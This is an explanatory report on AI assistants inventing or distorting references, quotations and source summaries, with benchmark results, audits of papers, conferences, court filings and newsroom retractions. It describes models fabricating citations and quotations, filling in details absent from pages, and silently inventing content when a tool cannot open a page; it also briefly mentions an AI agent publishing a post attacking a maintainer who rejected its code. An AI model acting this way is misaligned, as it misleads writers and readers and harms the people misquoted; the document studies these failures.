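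Naser also reports that in 3,030 attempts, no model produced a formal citation unless the prompt requested one, and concludes that requests for citations cause the inventions. However, the prompts in that part of the test told the models not to cite anything, so the result shows that the models obeyed but doesn't show what they would have done with no instruction either way. Naboulsi's finding that fully trained assistants fabricate more when asked for citations is better evidence that requests matter.

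Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested stronger and more recent models in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*. They took 69 passages from published biomedical papers, removed one reference from each and asked the models to supply it, again without search. Of 24,518 responses, 55.4% named a paper the researchers could not find in any of four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the rate was 35.3%. Both rates may be higher than a writer would see in ordinary work, because 50 of the 69 passages had originally carried a fabricated reference, and some of those passages may have no obvious real paper to cite.

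Finding a real paper was only part of the task. The researchers also checked whether the journal, year and authors matched, and three of the better models did very differently on this:

| | Real paper with a working identifier | Authors right, among those papers | Everything right, among all responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.6% | 78.7% | 54.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 75.8% | 68.4% | 48.1% |
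| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 76.6% | 28.7% | 19.9% |

Opus 4.6 had the highest score for complete accuracy of all 26 models, but nearly half its responses contained an error or gave no usable reference. When a model identified a real paper, it usually gave the correct year and gave the correct journal 97% of the time, but it gave the correct authors only 52% of the time. When the authors were wrong, the model had typically named the first one correctly and invented the others. An editor who checks only the title and the first surname would miss most of these errors.

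The lowest rate of invention, 10.2%, belonged to Claude Opus 4.8, largely because it declined 52.1% of the requests. Among the requests it did answer, the rate was

10.2 / (100 − 52.1) ≈ 21%

So when Opus 4.8 gives a writer a reference, the risk that it is invented is about twice the headline figure. Sonnet 4.5, which hardly ever declined, invented 13.0%. These figures may not apply to models released since.

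Most people now use assistants that can search the web, which should make it easier to cite real works. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, gave GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a full bibliographic entry, with search switched on. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the entries were entirely correct. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for famous ones, so the models still seem to rely on memory even when they can look a paper up. Some entries had a single wrong detail, while others had the wrong authors, title and venue, as though the model had described another paper. Because the researchers named a real paper each time, the test measures how often models get the details of real works wrong, and can't show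 how often a model with search would invent a work.

### Why the rate in print is so much lower

Invented references are much rarer in published papers than in the lists models produce on request. *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) offers the clearest comparison because it used the same software and matching threshold for both. Of 331,809 references that 13 models generated on request, 50.3% had no match. Of 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight conferences on AI and computer security, the software flagged 2,530, or about 0.1%. After a month of checking by hand, the team confirmed 739 as invalid, about one in 3,000 of all the published references examined.

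The gap is large because a printed reference has a different history from a generated one. Authors find most of their references by other means, and they discard some of an assistant's suggestions when they fail to find the paper. A simple model of the process is

share invented in print = a × f × s

where a is the share of a paper's references that come from an assistant, f is the share of those that the assistant invents, and s is the share of inventions that get past the author and everyone else who checks. Suppose a is 10%, f is 20% and s is 25%. The printed rate is then 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.25, or 0.5%. But authors who take 40% of their references from an assistant that invents only 2.5%, and who miss half the inventions, would also end up with 0.5%. A low rate in print therefore says little about how reliable the assistants are, and it can rise while they improve if more authors use them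 or check less.

The tests are also harder than what many authors ask models to do. Xu and colleagues had each model list 10, 20 or 30 references at once on a broad topic. The models did especially badly on recent work. About 28% of the references they dated to 2000 were invalid, compared with 99% of those dated to 2025. An author who asks for one well-known paper is much more likely to get a valid reference.

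### An estimate from 2.5 million papers

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, made the broadest estimate of how many invented references reach the scientific literature. They examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers, mostly from 2020 to August 2025. Three of their four sources, arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, hold preprints, which authors post before or without peer review. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical articles, and they sampled 10% of the recent ones.

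Their software searched for each cited title in two large indexes and found 95.1% of them. A language model then helped remove websites and other non-academic sources and correct titles the software had misread. This left 1.54% unmatched, and a search of Google Scholar reduced that share further. The remaining references included real but obscure works, formatting errors and inventions, and the method does not try to classify each one.

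Instead, Zhao and colleagues compared the unmatched share with its level before people began using language models widely. The share had been fairly steady until late 2022, so they treated that level as the normal rate of error and counted only the excess as invented. If 1.0% of references had no match in 2021 and 1.4% had none in 2025, for instance, the estimate would be 0.4%. These are the results for August 2025:

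| Archive | Main subjects | Estimated share of references invented | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Physics, mathematics, computing | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | Biology | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | Social sciences, law, humanities | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | Medicine and biology | 0.27% | 8,140 |

If the trends continued to the end of the year, the four archives gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest the delay reflects the later arrival of assistants that search for literature and write citations themselves.

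The invented references were mostly spread thinly over many papers. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references had no match rose by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half had no match rose by only 0.1 points. A reader who finds that most of a paper's references are sound still can't safely assume that the rest exist.

Several patterns support the view that language models caused most of the increase. Invented references were more common in arXiv subfields where abstracts showed more signs of AI-assisted writing, and the same was true of individual papers. Solo authors and small teams had more invented references than large teams, and affected papers had senior authors who had published less before 2023. But the evidence is statistical, and anything else that made titles harder to match after 2022 would also have inflated the estimate.

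The method also undercounts in some ways. It checks only titles, so it misses references that pair a real title with invented authors. It also misses real works cited for claims they don't contain, a problem Zhao and colleagues believe is more common.

Moderation and journal review removed only a minority of invented references. These were 4.5 times as common in manuscripts that arXiv's moderators rejected as in those they accepted, but an estimated 78.8% of them still passed moderation. The moderators do not systematically check reference lists, so they probably rejected many of these manuscripts for other faults. When the researchers traced 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with unmatched references to their published versions, 85.3% of the invented references were still there.

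### Why audits disagree

In a second large audit, published in *The Lancet* in 2026, Topaz and colleagues found far fewer cases in biomedical journals. They identified 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. In one article on urinary surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) compares the audit with the work of Zhao's team.

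The estimate by Zhao and colleagues implies a much larger problem. Papers in their PubMed Central sample had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means about one invented reference for every seven papers.

Most of the difference probably comes from what each audit could count. The *Lancet* audit covered only references with a DOI or a PubMed number, and the researchers confirmed the suspicious cases individually. Its total is best read as a minimum because it leaves out invented references that had neither identifier. Zhao and colleagues estimated an excess across a whole archive without confirming individual cases, so their figure includes inventions that nobody could prove but depends on the baseline being right. The steep rise that both audits found is more reliable than either rate.

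İlter's own study shows how badly an audit can go wrong. Its first version, from January 2026, reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models could not be traced. After a reader's question, İlter checked again, using the authors' source files instead of text extracted from PDFs, and found 13 fabricated references out of 9,012, or 0.14%. The original software had damaged valid identifiers by attaching neighbouring text to them. It had also read no citations from 16 of the papers, which contained nine of the 13 fabrications. A constant error of this sort would distort an estimate like Zhao's less, because it would also appear in the baseline and cancel out.

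### Invented references at conferences

Computer science conferences have received the closest attention, partly because their proceedings are public. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) examined all 17,842 papers from three major computational linguistics conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) in 2024 and 2025. Software flagged suspicious references in 2,950 papers. The researchers then checked each paper's flagged references by hand, stopping at the first invented one. They found at least one in 295 papers, a tenth of those flagged.

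Of the 295 papers, 20 were from 2024 (0.28% of that year's total) and 275 were from 2025 (2.6%). The share was 3.7% at EMNLP 2025, the latest of the six events, where most of the affected papers were in the main programme or its companion volume rather than in workshops. These figures are minimums because the software mainly checked references to papers in the field's own archive or on arXiv. Badalova and Mayr report that final checks at ACL in 2026 found citations to non-existent works in more than 100 accepted papers.

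Bienz, Pearson and Garcia de Gonzalo (2026), in *The Case of the Mysterious Citations*, compared the proceedings of four high-performance computing conferences from before and after chatbots arrived. They found no invented or substantially retitled works cited in 2021 and 38 in 2025, in 13 of 353 papers. All four conferences required authors to disclose their use of AI, but none of the papers acknowledged using it to generate citations.

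One of the works they could not find in any journal or proceedings was on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can post a paper. It was unfinished, with empty figures, and an account had uploaded it on the day of the conference's submission deadline. The account has since posted 40 similar papers.

The best-known cases come from NeurIPS, one of the leading AI conferences. GPTZero, a company that makes AI-detection software, scanned 4,841 of the papers accepted in 2025 and confirmed 100 invented citations in 53 of them, about 1%. Between three and five experts had reviewed each paper. Ansari (2026), in *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, sorted the 100 citations by what was wrong with them:

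- 66 were invented throughout.
- 27 mixed real and false details, such as a real title with the wrong authors.
- Four gave a working identifier that led to an unrelated paper.
- Two contained unfinished template text, including an author called "Firstname Lastname".
- One had a plausible title that could not be traced, and possibly a real author.

Ansari sorted all the citations alone, and some of the boundaries between categories are debatable. The paper emphasizes that every citation failed in more than one way, but this result was inevitable because the coding procedure assigned each citation a second category. The distribution across papers is more informative. Of the 53 papers, 49 had only one or two invented citations, which agrees with Zhao and colleagues' finding that such citations are spread thinly.

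Another audit of the same conference gives a much higher figure. In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) report that roughly one in twenty NeurIPS papers from 2025 contains at least two likely hallucinated references. They count non-existent works and serious mismatches in the author list, but not small errors in the year or venue. GPTZero's list also includes real papers with the wrong authors, so differing definitions can't explain the whole gap. The software Russinovich and colleagues used may flag too many references. In a small test by Badalova and Mayr, it wrongly flagged 36 of 71 sound references, although the audit included a second web search for unresolved cases. GPTZero, by contrast, counted only cases that its staff confirmed. The true share of NeurIPS papers with an invented reference is probably above 1%, but it is unclear by how much.

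In other fields the numbers are still small. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), a study of computing education research, confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers. At the field's main symposium, the number rose from 3 in the 2025 proceedings to 17 in 2026. In one example, the title and venue are correct, but all the listed authors are prominent researchers who had nothing to do with the paper.

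An invented reference does not prove that a paper's authors used AI to write it, because they may have copied the reference from a database or another paper's bibliography. Sakai and colleagues found a Google Scholar entry for a non-existent paper on "distraction-based attack prompts". It appeared to be a real publication from ACL 2024, and more than one paper had cited it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of such entries. A search that finds only citations of a work is therefore poor evidence that the work exists.

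### Consultancy reports and court filings

Invented references also appear in professional documents, even those from organisations with the staff to check them, though the evidence is mostly individual cases. In 2025 Deloitte's Australian firm gave the Australian government a report with fabricated citations, and it refunded about A$98,000, as Ansari notes. The US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health also cited works that do not exist, which readers discovered only after publication.

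In court filings, the invented works are usually earlier judgments. A lawyer cites a case, and the judge or the opposing side can't find it. Both large firms and people representing themselves have made this mistake. In April 2026 the New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell said that one of its filings contained errors caused by AI hallucinations. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI, and journalists often quote its running total.

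That total has no denominator, so it can't show how often filings contain invented material. The database includes a case only after someone has noticed the invention and a court has dealt with it in a decision, so it misses filings that nobody checked and those that a lawyer quietly corrected. The count can rise because more filings contain inventions, because lawyers file more documents, or because judges have started to look up every citation. The consultancy cases have the same limitation, since a few embarrassing reports can't show what share of a firm's work is affected.

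Estimating a rate would require checking every reference in a random sample of filings or reports, including those nobody has complained about. Zhao and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in law, government and journalism than in science, because those fields have weaker indexes and fewer layers of review. That is a reasonable guess, but their data cover only research papers.

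## Invented, reworded and misattributed quotations

An editor who doubts a reference can look for the work in an index, but no index covers everything a person has said or written, so a quotation that a search fails to find may still be real. A quotation can also be partly right. The speaker and the occasion may be real, and the speaker may even hold the opinion, although a language model wrote the words.

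### How a false quotation enters a draft

A false quotation can enter a draft in at least six ways. The table gives an invented example of each. The bridge engineer Ruth Calder and her memoir, letters and interviews are fictional.

| What goes wrong | What the source contains | What the draft prints |
|---|---|---|
| The model composes what a known person would plausibly say | Nothing by Calder about training engineers | "No engineer learns her trade from a drawing board," Calder said. |
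| The model recalls a real sentence almost exactly | "I told them that the piers would not be ready before September." | "I told them the piers could not be ready until September." |
| The model or the author puts quotation marks round a paraphrase | Two pages on how rain and unpaid wages delayed the work | "Rain and unpaid wages held us back," Calder wrote. |
| The model "improves" a genuine quotation during an edit | "I think we were maybe three weeks late by then." | "By then, we were three weeks late." |
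| The model credits real words to the wrong work | A sentence in a letter of 1929 | The same sentence, credited to her memoir of 1934 |
| The model supplies quotations from a page that the tool could not open | An interview behind a paywall, headlined "Calder looks back" | "I am proudest of the men who built it," she told the paper. |

Invented quotations can sound convincing because a model has learned a well-known person's opinions and style from a large amount of text. In May 2026 the Norwegian news site Nettavisen published a remark about plastic ketchup sachets attributed to Anja Bakken Riise, the former head of an environmental organisation. Journalisten's *Norsk tidning fälls för AI-genererat citat* (2026) reports that an AI tool had made up the remark, and that the reporter admitted this when the organisation objected. Nettavisen removed the quotation the same day, but Norway's press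 council still ruled against the site.

Sometimes both the quotation and the speaker are invented. In a post that Techdirt republished, Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, names five nonexistent EFF experts whom a site called News-USA Today had quoted within two months. The site published quotations from a nonexistent EFF executive director after EFF contacted it.

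A model may also invent quotations when a tool can't open a page, and the user then has more reason to trust them. Suppose a writer pastes in a link and asks for the best quotations. If the site blocks automated readers, the model may have only the address, the headline and the request to work from. It should report the failure. If it instead writes the kind of remarks such an article would contain, the writer will naturally assume they came from the page.

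A paraphrase becomes a misquotation when someone puts quotation marks around it. The model may add them when a user asks for the key quotations from a long speech, or the user may paste the model's summary into their notes and later mistake it for the speaker's words. If the paraphrase is accurate, checking whether the speaker holds that view won't expose the error.

Editing a quotation can change its meaning. In the example, the edit removes "I think" and "maybe", so Calder sounds certain about something she was unsure of. An author who checked the quotation before the edit may see no reason to check it again.

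When a draft attributes a real quotation to the wrong work, a search for the words will still find them, and a hurried checker may not go on to check the source. Chen and colleagues' experiments suggested that models recall the parts of a reference separately. Models may also recall a quotation separately from its source, although those experiments did not test quotations.

### Why models copy better than they remember

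To quote from memory, a model has to get every token right. The chances multiply, as they do for the references in a document, and a sentence of 30 words takes roughly 40 tokens. If the model has a 99% chance of choosing correctly at each step, the chance that the whole sentence is right is

0.99^40 ≈ 0.67

So about a third of its attempts would contain an error. At 95% per token, only about 13% of attempts would be exact.

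Models assign high probability to the exact wording of only a small share of what they have read. These tend to be passages that appear many times in the training text, such as scripture or famous speeches. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measured this because memorised text raises privacy and copyright problems. The researchers gave open models the start of a passage from the training text and calculated the chance that each model would continue it word for word. They counted a passage as extractable if that chance was at least one in 1,000. For OLMo 2 32B, only 1.42% of Wikipedia passages met this low standard. When the researchers also accepted continuations that differed by a few tokens, the share rose to at least 2.57%.

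Their example from *The Great Gatsby* shows how a near miss happens. Given the start of a passage from the novel, Llama 1 13B, an early model from Meta, had a 14.3% chance of producing the exact continuation. It had a 14.8% chance of producing one slightly wrong version and a 6.7% chance of producing another. If the model writes one of these three versions, the chance that it is the correct one is

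14.3 / (14.3 + 14.8 + 6.7) ≈ 40%

The most likely version is therefore wrong, and a reader who half remembers the novel probably wouldn't notice. Newer and larger models may have memorised more, but a writer can't tell from the output whether a model has memorised a particular passage.

Copying is much easier. If the source is in the context window, the model has the exact words available, and after it has written the first few words of a sentence, the supplied text strongly indicates the next one. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Verifiable by Construction* by asking models to quote from medical guidelines they had been given. Claude Opus 5 produced 1,065 quotations, and software that ignored small formatting differences found every one in the section the model cited. Of these quotations, 99.5% matched the source character for character.

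Smaller models copied less reliably. Only 69.0% of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations and 66.2% of GPT-4.1-mini's passed the same check. A model that does well on this task may still alter a quotation when it revises a draft, even with the correct wording in its context window, because the user has asked it to change the surrounding prose.

### Genuine quotations that prove too little

Zhang and colleagues wanted answers that a busy clinician could check without opening another document, so each quotation had to be copied accurately and had to establish the claim it accompanied.

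They tested fourteen models from six companies on 222 clinical questions about subjects such as blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. GPT-4o-mini had written the questions from sections of four American guidelines, so the guidelines should contain the answers. For each question, all fourteen models received the same guideline sections and an instruction to attach a verbatim quotation to every clinical claim. The researchers then put each claim through three tests:

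1. Does the claim have a citation attached to it?
2. Does at least one of its quotations appear in the cited section?
3. Do the quotations that passed the second test support every point in the claim?

A language model picked out the sentences that made clinical claims, and software then applied the first two tests. An LLM judge, a language model that grades other models' output, applied the third. It was given only the question, the claim and the quotations. The table shows the share of each model's claims that passed each test. The last column also counts claims for which the judge later found the missing evidence in the same guideline sections.

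| | Citation attached | Verbatim quotation | Full support | Full support possible from the same sections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Opus 5 made 658 claims, of which 645 had a verbatim quotation. The judge found that the quotations fully supported 244 of these claims, partly supported 399, did not support two and contradicted none. Opus 5's low score for full support therefore does not mean that it invented most of its claims.

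Of the 401 claims that their quotations did not fully support, 347 added a detail that was missing from the quotation. In one answer, Opus 5 wrote that a pregnant patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day from 12 weeks' gestation to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation supported the dose and the purpose but did not mention when to start. Another 40 claims made a recommendation sound stronger than the quotation did, for example by changing "should" to "must".

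The judge then searched the guideline sections for evidence to support the added details. It found enough for 316 more of Opus 5's claims, which gives

(244 + 316) / 658 ≈ 85.1%

Opus 5 could therefore have supported most of its claims by choosing longer or better quotations from the text it already had. The extra search raised Haiku 4.5's score only to 38.6%, because more than two-fifths of its claims had no verbatim quotation.

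Opus 5's longer sentences explain part of the gap between it and GPT-5.4, because a sentence with more details needs more evidence. About half of Opus 5's quoted claims were 35 words or longer, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But even among claims under 25 words, the quotations fully supported only 59.3% of Opus 5's, compared with 81.0% of GPT-5.4's.

The exact percentages are less certain than the pattern. When the researchers ran the test three times, Opus 5 scored 37.1%, 43.4% and 43.2%, so the headline result is its worst. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was also one of the fourteen models under test. Two of the researchers graded 70 cases without seeing the judge's verdicts, and they agreed with it about as often as with each other. A second LLM judge gave Opus 5 almost the same score. Telling the models explicitly that their quotations must support every point improved most of the results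 but did not close the gap.

A writer who confirms that a quotation is genuine therefore still needs to check that it contains every detail in the sentence it is meant to support. A detail missing from the quotation may still be true, but the draft gives no evidence for it.

### The Ars Technica retraction

On 13 February 2026 the technology site Ars Technica published an article about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used charting library. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from an AI agent, which then apparently published a post attacking him. The Ars article quoted him as writing on his blog that "the boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace". As 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* points out, the blog contains no such sentence. Ars had not interviewed him,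 and he had not written any of the quotations that the article attributed to his blog.

Benj Edwards, one of the article's two authors, had argued in 2023 for calling chatbot errors confabulations. Aftermath's *Story About AI (Being Mean) Gets Pulled Because Journalist Used AI* reproduces his account. He was working from bed with COVID and a fever, adding material from a new post by Shambaugh to a draft from the day before. He tried to extract verbatim passages for his outline with an experimental tool built on Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. The tool refused to process the post. Edwards attributed the refusal to content rules, because the post described harassment. He then pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why.

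During that exchange, Edwards says, he "inadvertently ended up with a paraphrased version" of Shambaugh's words. The paraphrase went into his outline notes and then into the draft as a quotation, and he didn't check it against the blog. His co-author, Kyle Orland, trusted him to supply accurate quotations. Edwards says the two of them wrote the article themselves.

Shambaugh had guessed at a different cause. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* explains that his blog blocks AI agents from collecting its text. He supposed that the authors had asked ChatGPT or something similar for quotations, and that it made them up when it couldn't read the page. Techdirt's *Ars Technica Retracts Story Featuring Fake Quotes Made Up By AI* later presented the blocked page as the established cause. That conflicts with Edwards's statement that the first tool rejected the text because of its content and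 that ChatGPT received the text directly.

Edwards's account deserves more weight because he was the one using the tools. However, he wrote it afterwards, while still ill, and it doesn't include the conversation with ChatGPT. The false quotations fit either explanation. Shambaugh's follow-up post warns about agents that gather personal information at scale and can't be traced to anyone, so the quotations could be loose paraphrases of his views. But a model that knew only the subject of his post could have produced similar quotations.

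Whichever explanation is correct, searching the blog post for the quoted sentences would have exposed the error in minutes, since the post was only a couple of pages long. Shambaugh and the site's readers noticed the false quotations soon after publication, and Ars removed the article the same day. Its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, later said that a review of recent work had found no other cases. Ars already prohibited publishing AI-generated material unless it was labelled and included for demonstration. But Edwards had been using AI for research, and the generated words entered the article through his notes.

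### Other newsroom cases in 2026

On 14 April 2026 the *New York Times* quoted Pierre Poilievre, the leader of Canada's Conservative Party, as calling politicians who had switched parties "turncoats". It corrected the article on 1 May, according to Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre*. According to the editors' note, which Willison (2026) reproduces, the remark was an AI-generated summary of Poilievre's views that "A.I. rendered as a quotation". The corrected article quotes a speech he gave in April, in which he did not call those politicians "turncoats".

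A reader seems to have brought the error to light. Unpublished's *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*, a repost of an article from the Canadian magazine *The Walrus*, says a reader questioned the quotation on Bluesky the day after publication. The false version stayed online for another 16 days.

Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper *NRC*, wrote a newsletter about journalism as a fellow at the publisher Mediahuis. DutchNews' *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (2026) reports that *NRC* investigated 53 of his pieces and found false quotations in 15 (28%). Vandermeersch said he had relied on AI summaries, "trusting they were accurate", according to The Journal's *Mediahuis suspends senior journalist for using fabricated quotes produced by AI*.

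At the Danish newspaper *Berlingske*, by contrast, the problem seems to have been confined to one article. A May report on protecting drinking water contained invented quotations, passages and people. The paper suspended the reporter and had an outside consultant examine the reporter's other articles since the start of the year. B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026) reports that the consultant found small mistakes in four of them but no more errors from AI.

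There appears to be no good estimate of how often the quotations in published work come from AI. The trade publication Press Gazette keeps a running list of newsroom cases, which Tobitt (2026) describes in *AI journalism mistakes* as a round-up of the main examples. Columbia Journalism Review calls fake quotations and citations "a growing menace" but gives no rate. As with court filings, estimating a rate would require a random sample. Quotations are also harder to check than references because for many interviews only the reporter has the recording or notes.

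The known cases are also a biased sample. Shambaugh could say at once that he had never written the words attributed to him, but a dead author can't object, and a living one may not notice a small change. The newsroom cases here involve invented remarks or paraphrases presented as quotations. They don't show how often an assistant rewords a genuine quotation during an edit or credits it to the wrong book, and those errors are much less likely to make the news.

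## Errors in reports and summaries written from real sources

A draft can misreport what its sources found even if it contains no invented references or quotations. Zhao and colleagues believe that such misreporting is more common in research papers than invented references. Web search makes it relatively more important, because an assistant that searches will mostly cite pages that exist.

### From the question to the citation

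An assistant with search turns the user's question into one or more queries. A search engine returns a list of pages, usually with a title and a short extract for each. The assistant opens some of the pages, and software puts all or part of their text into the context window. The assistant then picks out what seems relevant, combines it into an answer and adds citations. For a long report, it may repeat these steps many times.

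Suppose a writer asks how much street trees cool cities. In one relevant study, invented for this example, the air on six tree-lined streets in Lyon was on average 1.8°C cooler on hot July afternoons than the air on six nearby streets without trees. The difference was similar for every species of tree and disappeared after sunset. On the last page, the researchers warn that the tree-lined streets also carried less traffic, which may explain part of the difference.

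Errors can begin with the search query. For example, if someone asks a question assuming that trees cool cities, and the assistant searches for "street trees cool cities", it will tend to find pages that support the assumption. It may miss a study that found no cooling at night if the study uses different words, such as "canopy" and "nocturnal air temperature". The answer could then be one-sided even if it describes every source correctly.

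Next, the assistant has to choose among the results, which might include the Lyon study, a newspaper article about it, an encyclopedia entry and a page from a company that sells trees. If the assistant cites the company, the linked page will make the claim but be weak evidence for it. Models differ in which sources they choose. In *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark that tests answers with citations, Claude cited encyclopedic sources much more than GPT did, and GPT more often found research papers.

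A research paper is usually the better source, but only if the assistant can read it. *HalluHard* notes that many papers are available mainly as PDFs, which the models it tested could not open directly from search results. An assistant that can't open the PDF may have only the title, the search engine's extract or the abstract. It would miss the Lyon researchers' warning about traffic, but its citation would look the same as if it had read the whole paper.

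An assistant may supply a detail that a page lacks, even when it has the full page. Earn Honest Dollar's *Calling the AI bluff*, a small test from September 2026 by a marketplace for AI agents, used pairs of web pages that differed by one line. One page contained a detail, such as the author's name, that the other lacked. Both contained a decoy, such as a fact-checker's name, which a careless reader might take for the author's. The testers counted how often 16 models filled in the missing detail.

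The models made up 70.7% of the missing details without a warning, and 20.2% with a warning to leave those fields empty and not guess. Gemini 3.8 Flash, one of the two best models with the warning, went from 14 invented details in 36 cases to one. The warning also said that an empty field was acceptable, which may explain some of the improvement. Each model had only one run, on pages designed to mislead, so the ranking is less reliable than the overall drop.

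Three commercial services that extract data from web pages received the same warning as the models but did worse as a group, inventing 47 of 103 missing details (46%). An assistant that reads the web through such a service could receive an invented author or date along with the genuine text and have no way to tell them apart.

Assistants also often drop qualifications at this stage. An assistant working on a long report may shorten "1.8°C cooler on hot afternoons" to "1.8°C cooler" in its notes. If it later writes from the notes without rereading the source, it has no record that the figure was for hot afternoons.

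An assistant that combines sources can report a finding that none of them contains. Suppose the assistant also finds a study, again invented, of nine Spanish cities, in which shaded road surfaces were up to 12°C cooler than sunlit ones. It writes that "studies in ten cities found that street trees lower temperatures by up to 12°C" and cites both. Both numbers are right, but the Lyon study measured air temperature and the Spanish one measured the temperature of road surfaces. A writer who opens either study will find part of the claim there and may assume that the rest is in the other.

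Finally, an assistant may write a sentence first, partly from its training, and then look for a source to attach. The search will probably find a source on the same subject, but that source may not show that the sentence is true. A reader can't see whether the assistant found the source before or after writing the sentence.

### A real study and an overstated claim

Suppose the finished draft contains the sentence "Planting street trees cools cities by 1.8°C" and cites the Lyon study. The study exists, the link works and the figure is correct. An editor who opens the abstract and searches for "1.8" will find it next to the words "trees" and "cooler".

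The sentence nevertheless claims much more than the researchers found. They studied 12 streets in one city, and the draft refers to cities in general. They found a difference on hot afternoons and none after sunset. If the cooling lasted eight hours and was zero for the other 16, the average over a full day would be

1.8 × 8/24 = 0.6°C

A council that wanted to protect people from hot nights would be badly misled. The word "planting" is also a problem, because the researchers only compared existing streets, which differed in traffic as well as trees.

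An accurate version would be about five times as long as the original: "On hot July afternoons in Lyon, the air on six tree-lined streets was on average 1.8°C cooler than on six nearby streets without trees, although lighter traffic may explain part of the difference." If the writer asks the assistant to make the paragraph shorter and livelier, the qualifications are the obvious words to cut.

### Naming the errors

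*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) sorts these errors into eight specific types and a category for everything else. It compares the sentence containing the citation with the passage in the cited work that should support it. The table applies the paper's definitions to the Lyon study.

| Kind of error | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric error | A figure changes | The tree-lined streets were 8.1°C cooler. |
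| Opposite | The finding is reversed | The tree-lined streets were 1.8°C warmer. |
| Entity error | A name, place or similar detail changes | The study took place in Lille. |
| Tortured phrase | An odd phrase replaces a standard term | The study measured "atmosphere hotness". |
| Over-generalisation | A specific finding becomes a broad one | Street trees cool cities by 1.8°C. |
| Over-specific | A general finding becomes a narrow one | Only streets with plane trees were cooler. |
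| Partial evidence | The source supports part of the sentence and doesn't address the rest | The tree-lined streets were cooler and had cleaner air. |
| No evidence | Nothing in the source supports the claim | Street trees raise house prices. |

An editor with little understanding of the subject can often find the first four kinds of error by comparing names, figures and terms with the source. To find the other four, the editor has to work out what the evidence establishes. Liu and colleagues searched published papers and found real examples of all eight, so these errors are not unique to AI.

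They then assembled 1,453 citations, of which 504 were correct and 949 contained an error. The largest group of errors was "no evidence", with 431, and over-generalisation accounted for only 74. These numbers don't reflect how common each error is in real writing, because researchers made the faulty citations by deliberately distorting correct ones.

People don't always agree on how to classify an error. Two annotators independently labelled two small samples, and their agreement was 0.76 on one and 0.63 on the other, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The claim "Planting street trees cools cities by 1.8°C", for example, is hard to classify because it over-generalises from Lyon to all cities and also turns a comparison between streets into a claim about cause, an error that has no category of its own.

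Comparing a sentence with a passage also can't reveal every error in the steps above. If the assistant accurately cites the tree company's page, or a page that is five years out of date, the citation counts as correct, however poor the source is. And if the sentence is compared only with a study's abstract, a warning on the study's last page won't affect the result.

### How often answers with search fail

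*HalluHard* gives some of the most detailed figures on how much search helps. Its 950 opening questions cover legal cases, research questions, medical guidelines and programming, and models must cite a source for their factual claims. Each opening question has two follow-ups, so a conversation has three turns.

To limit the cost, the researchers used only 100 opening questions each for law, research and medicine, and took five claims at random from each answer, for at most 100 × 3 × 5 = 1,500 claims per model in each subject. An automated judge searched the web for each claim, read the full text of sources where it could, including PDFs, and checked whether the cited material supported the claim. A true statement could therefore fail if its source didn't contain it. In programming, the judge checked 600 whole answers per model and failed any answer with an invented installation step, import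 or function call.

The researchers tested two models with and without search. The table shows the percentage of claims that failed or, for programming, the percentage of answers that failed. GPT-5.2 ran with reasoning mode on.

| | GPT-5.2, no search | GPT-5.2, search | Claude Opus 4.5, no search | Claude Opus 4.5, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal cases | 33.5 | 35.6 | 44.8 | 33.0 |
| Research questions | 75.3 | 52.6 | 84.0 | 29.6 |
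| Medical guidelines | 74.0 | 48.8 | 85.6 | 29.2 |
| Programming | 32.2 | 15.8 | 25.7 | 29.0 |
| Average | 53.8 | 38.2 | 60.0 | 30.2 |

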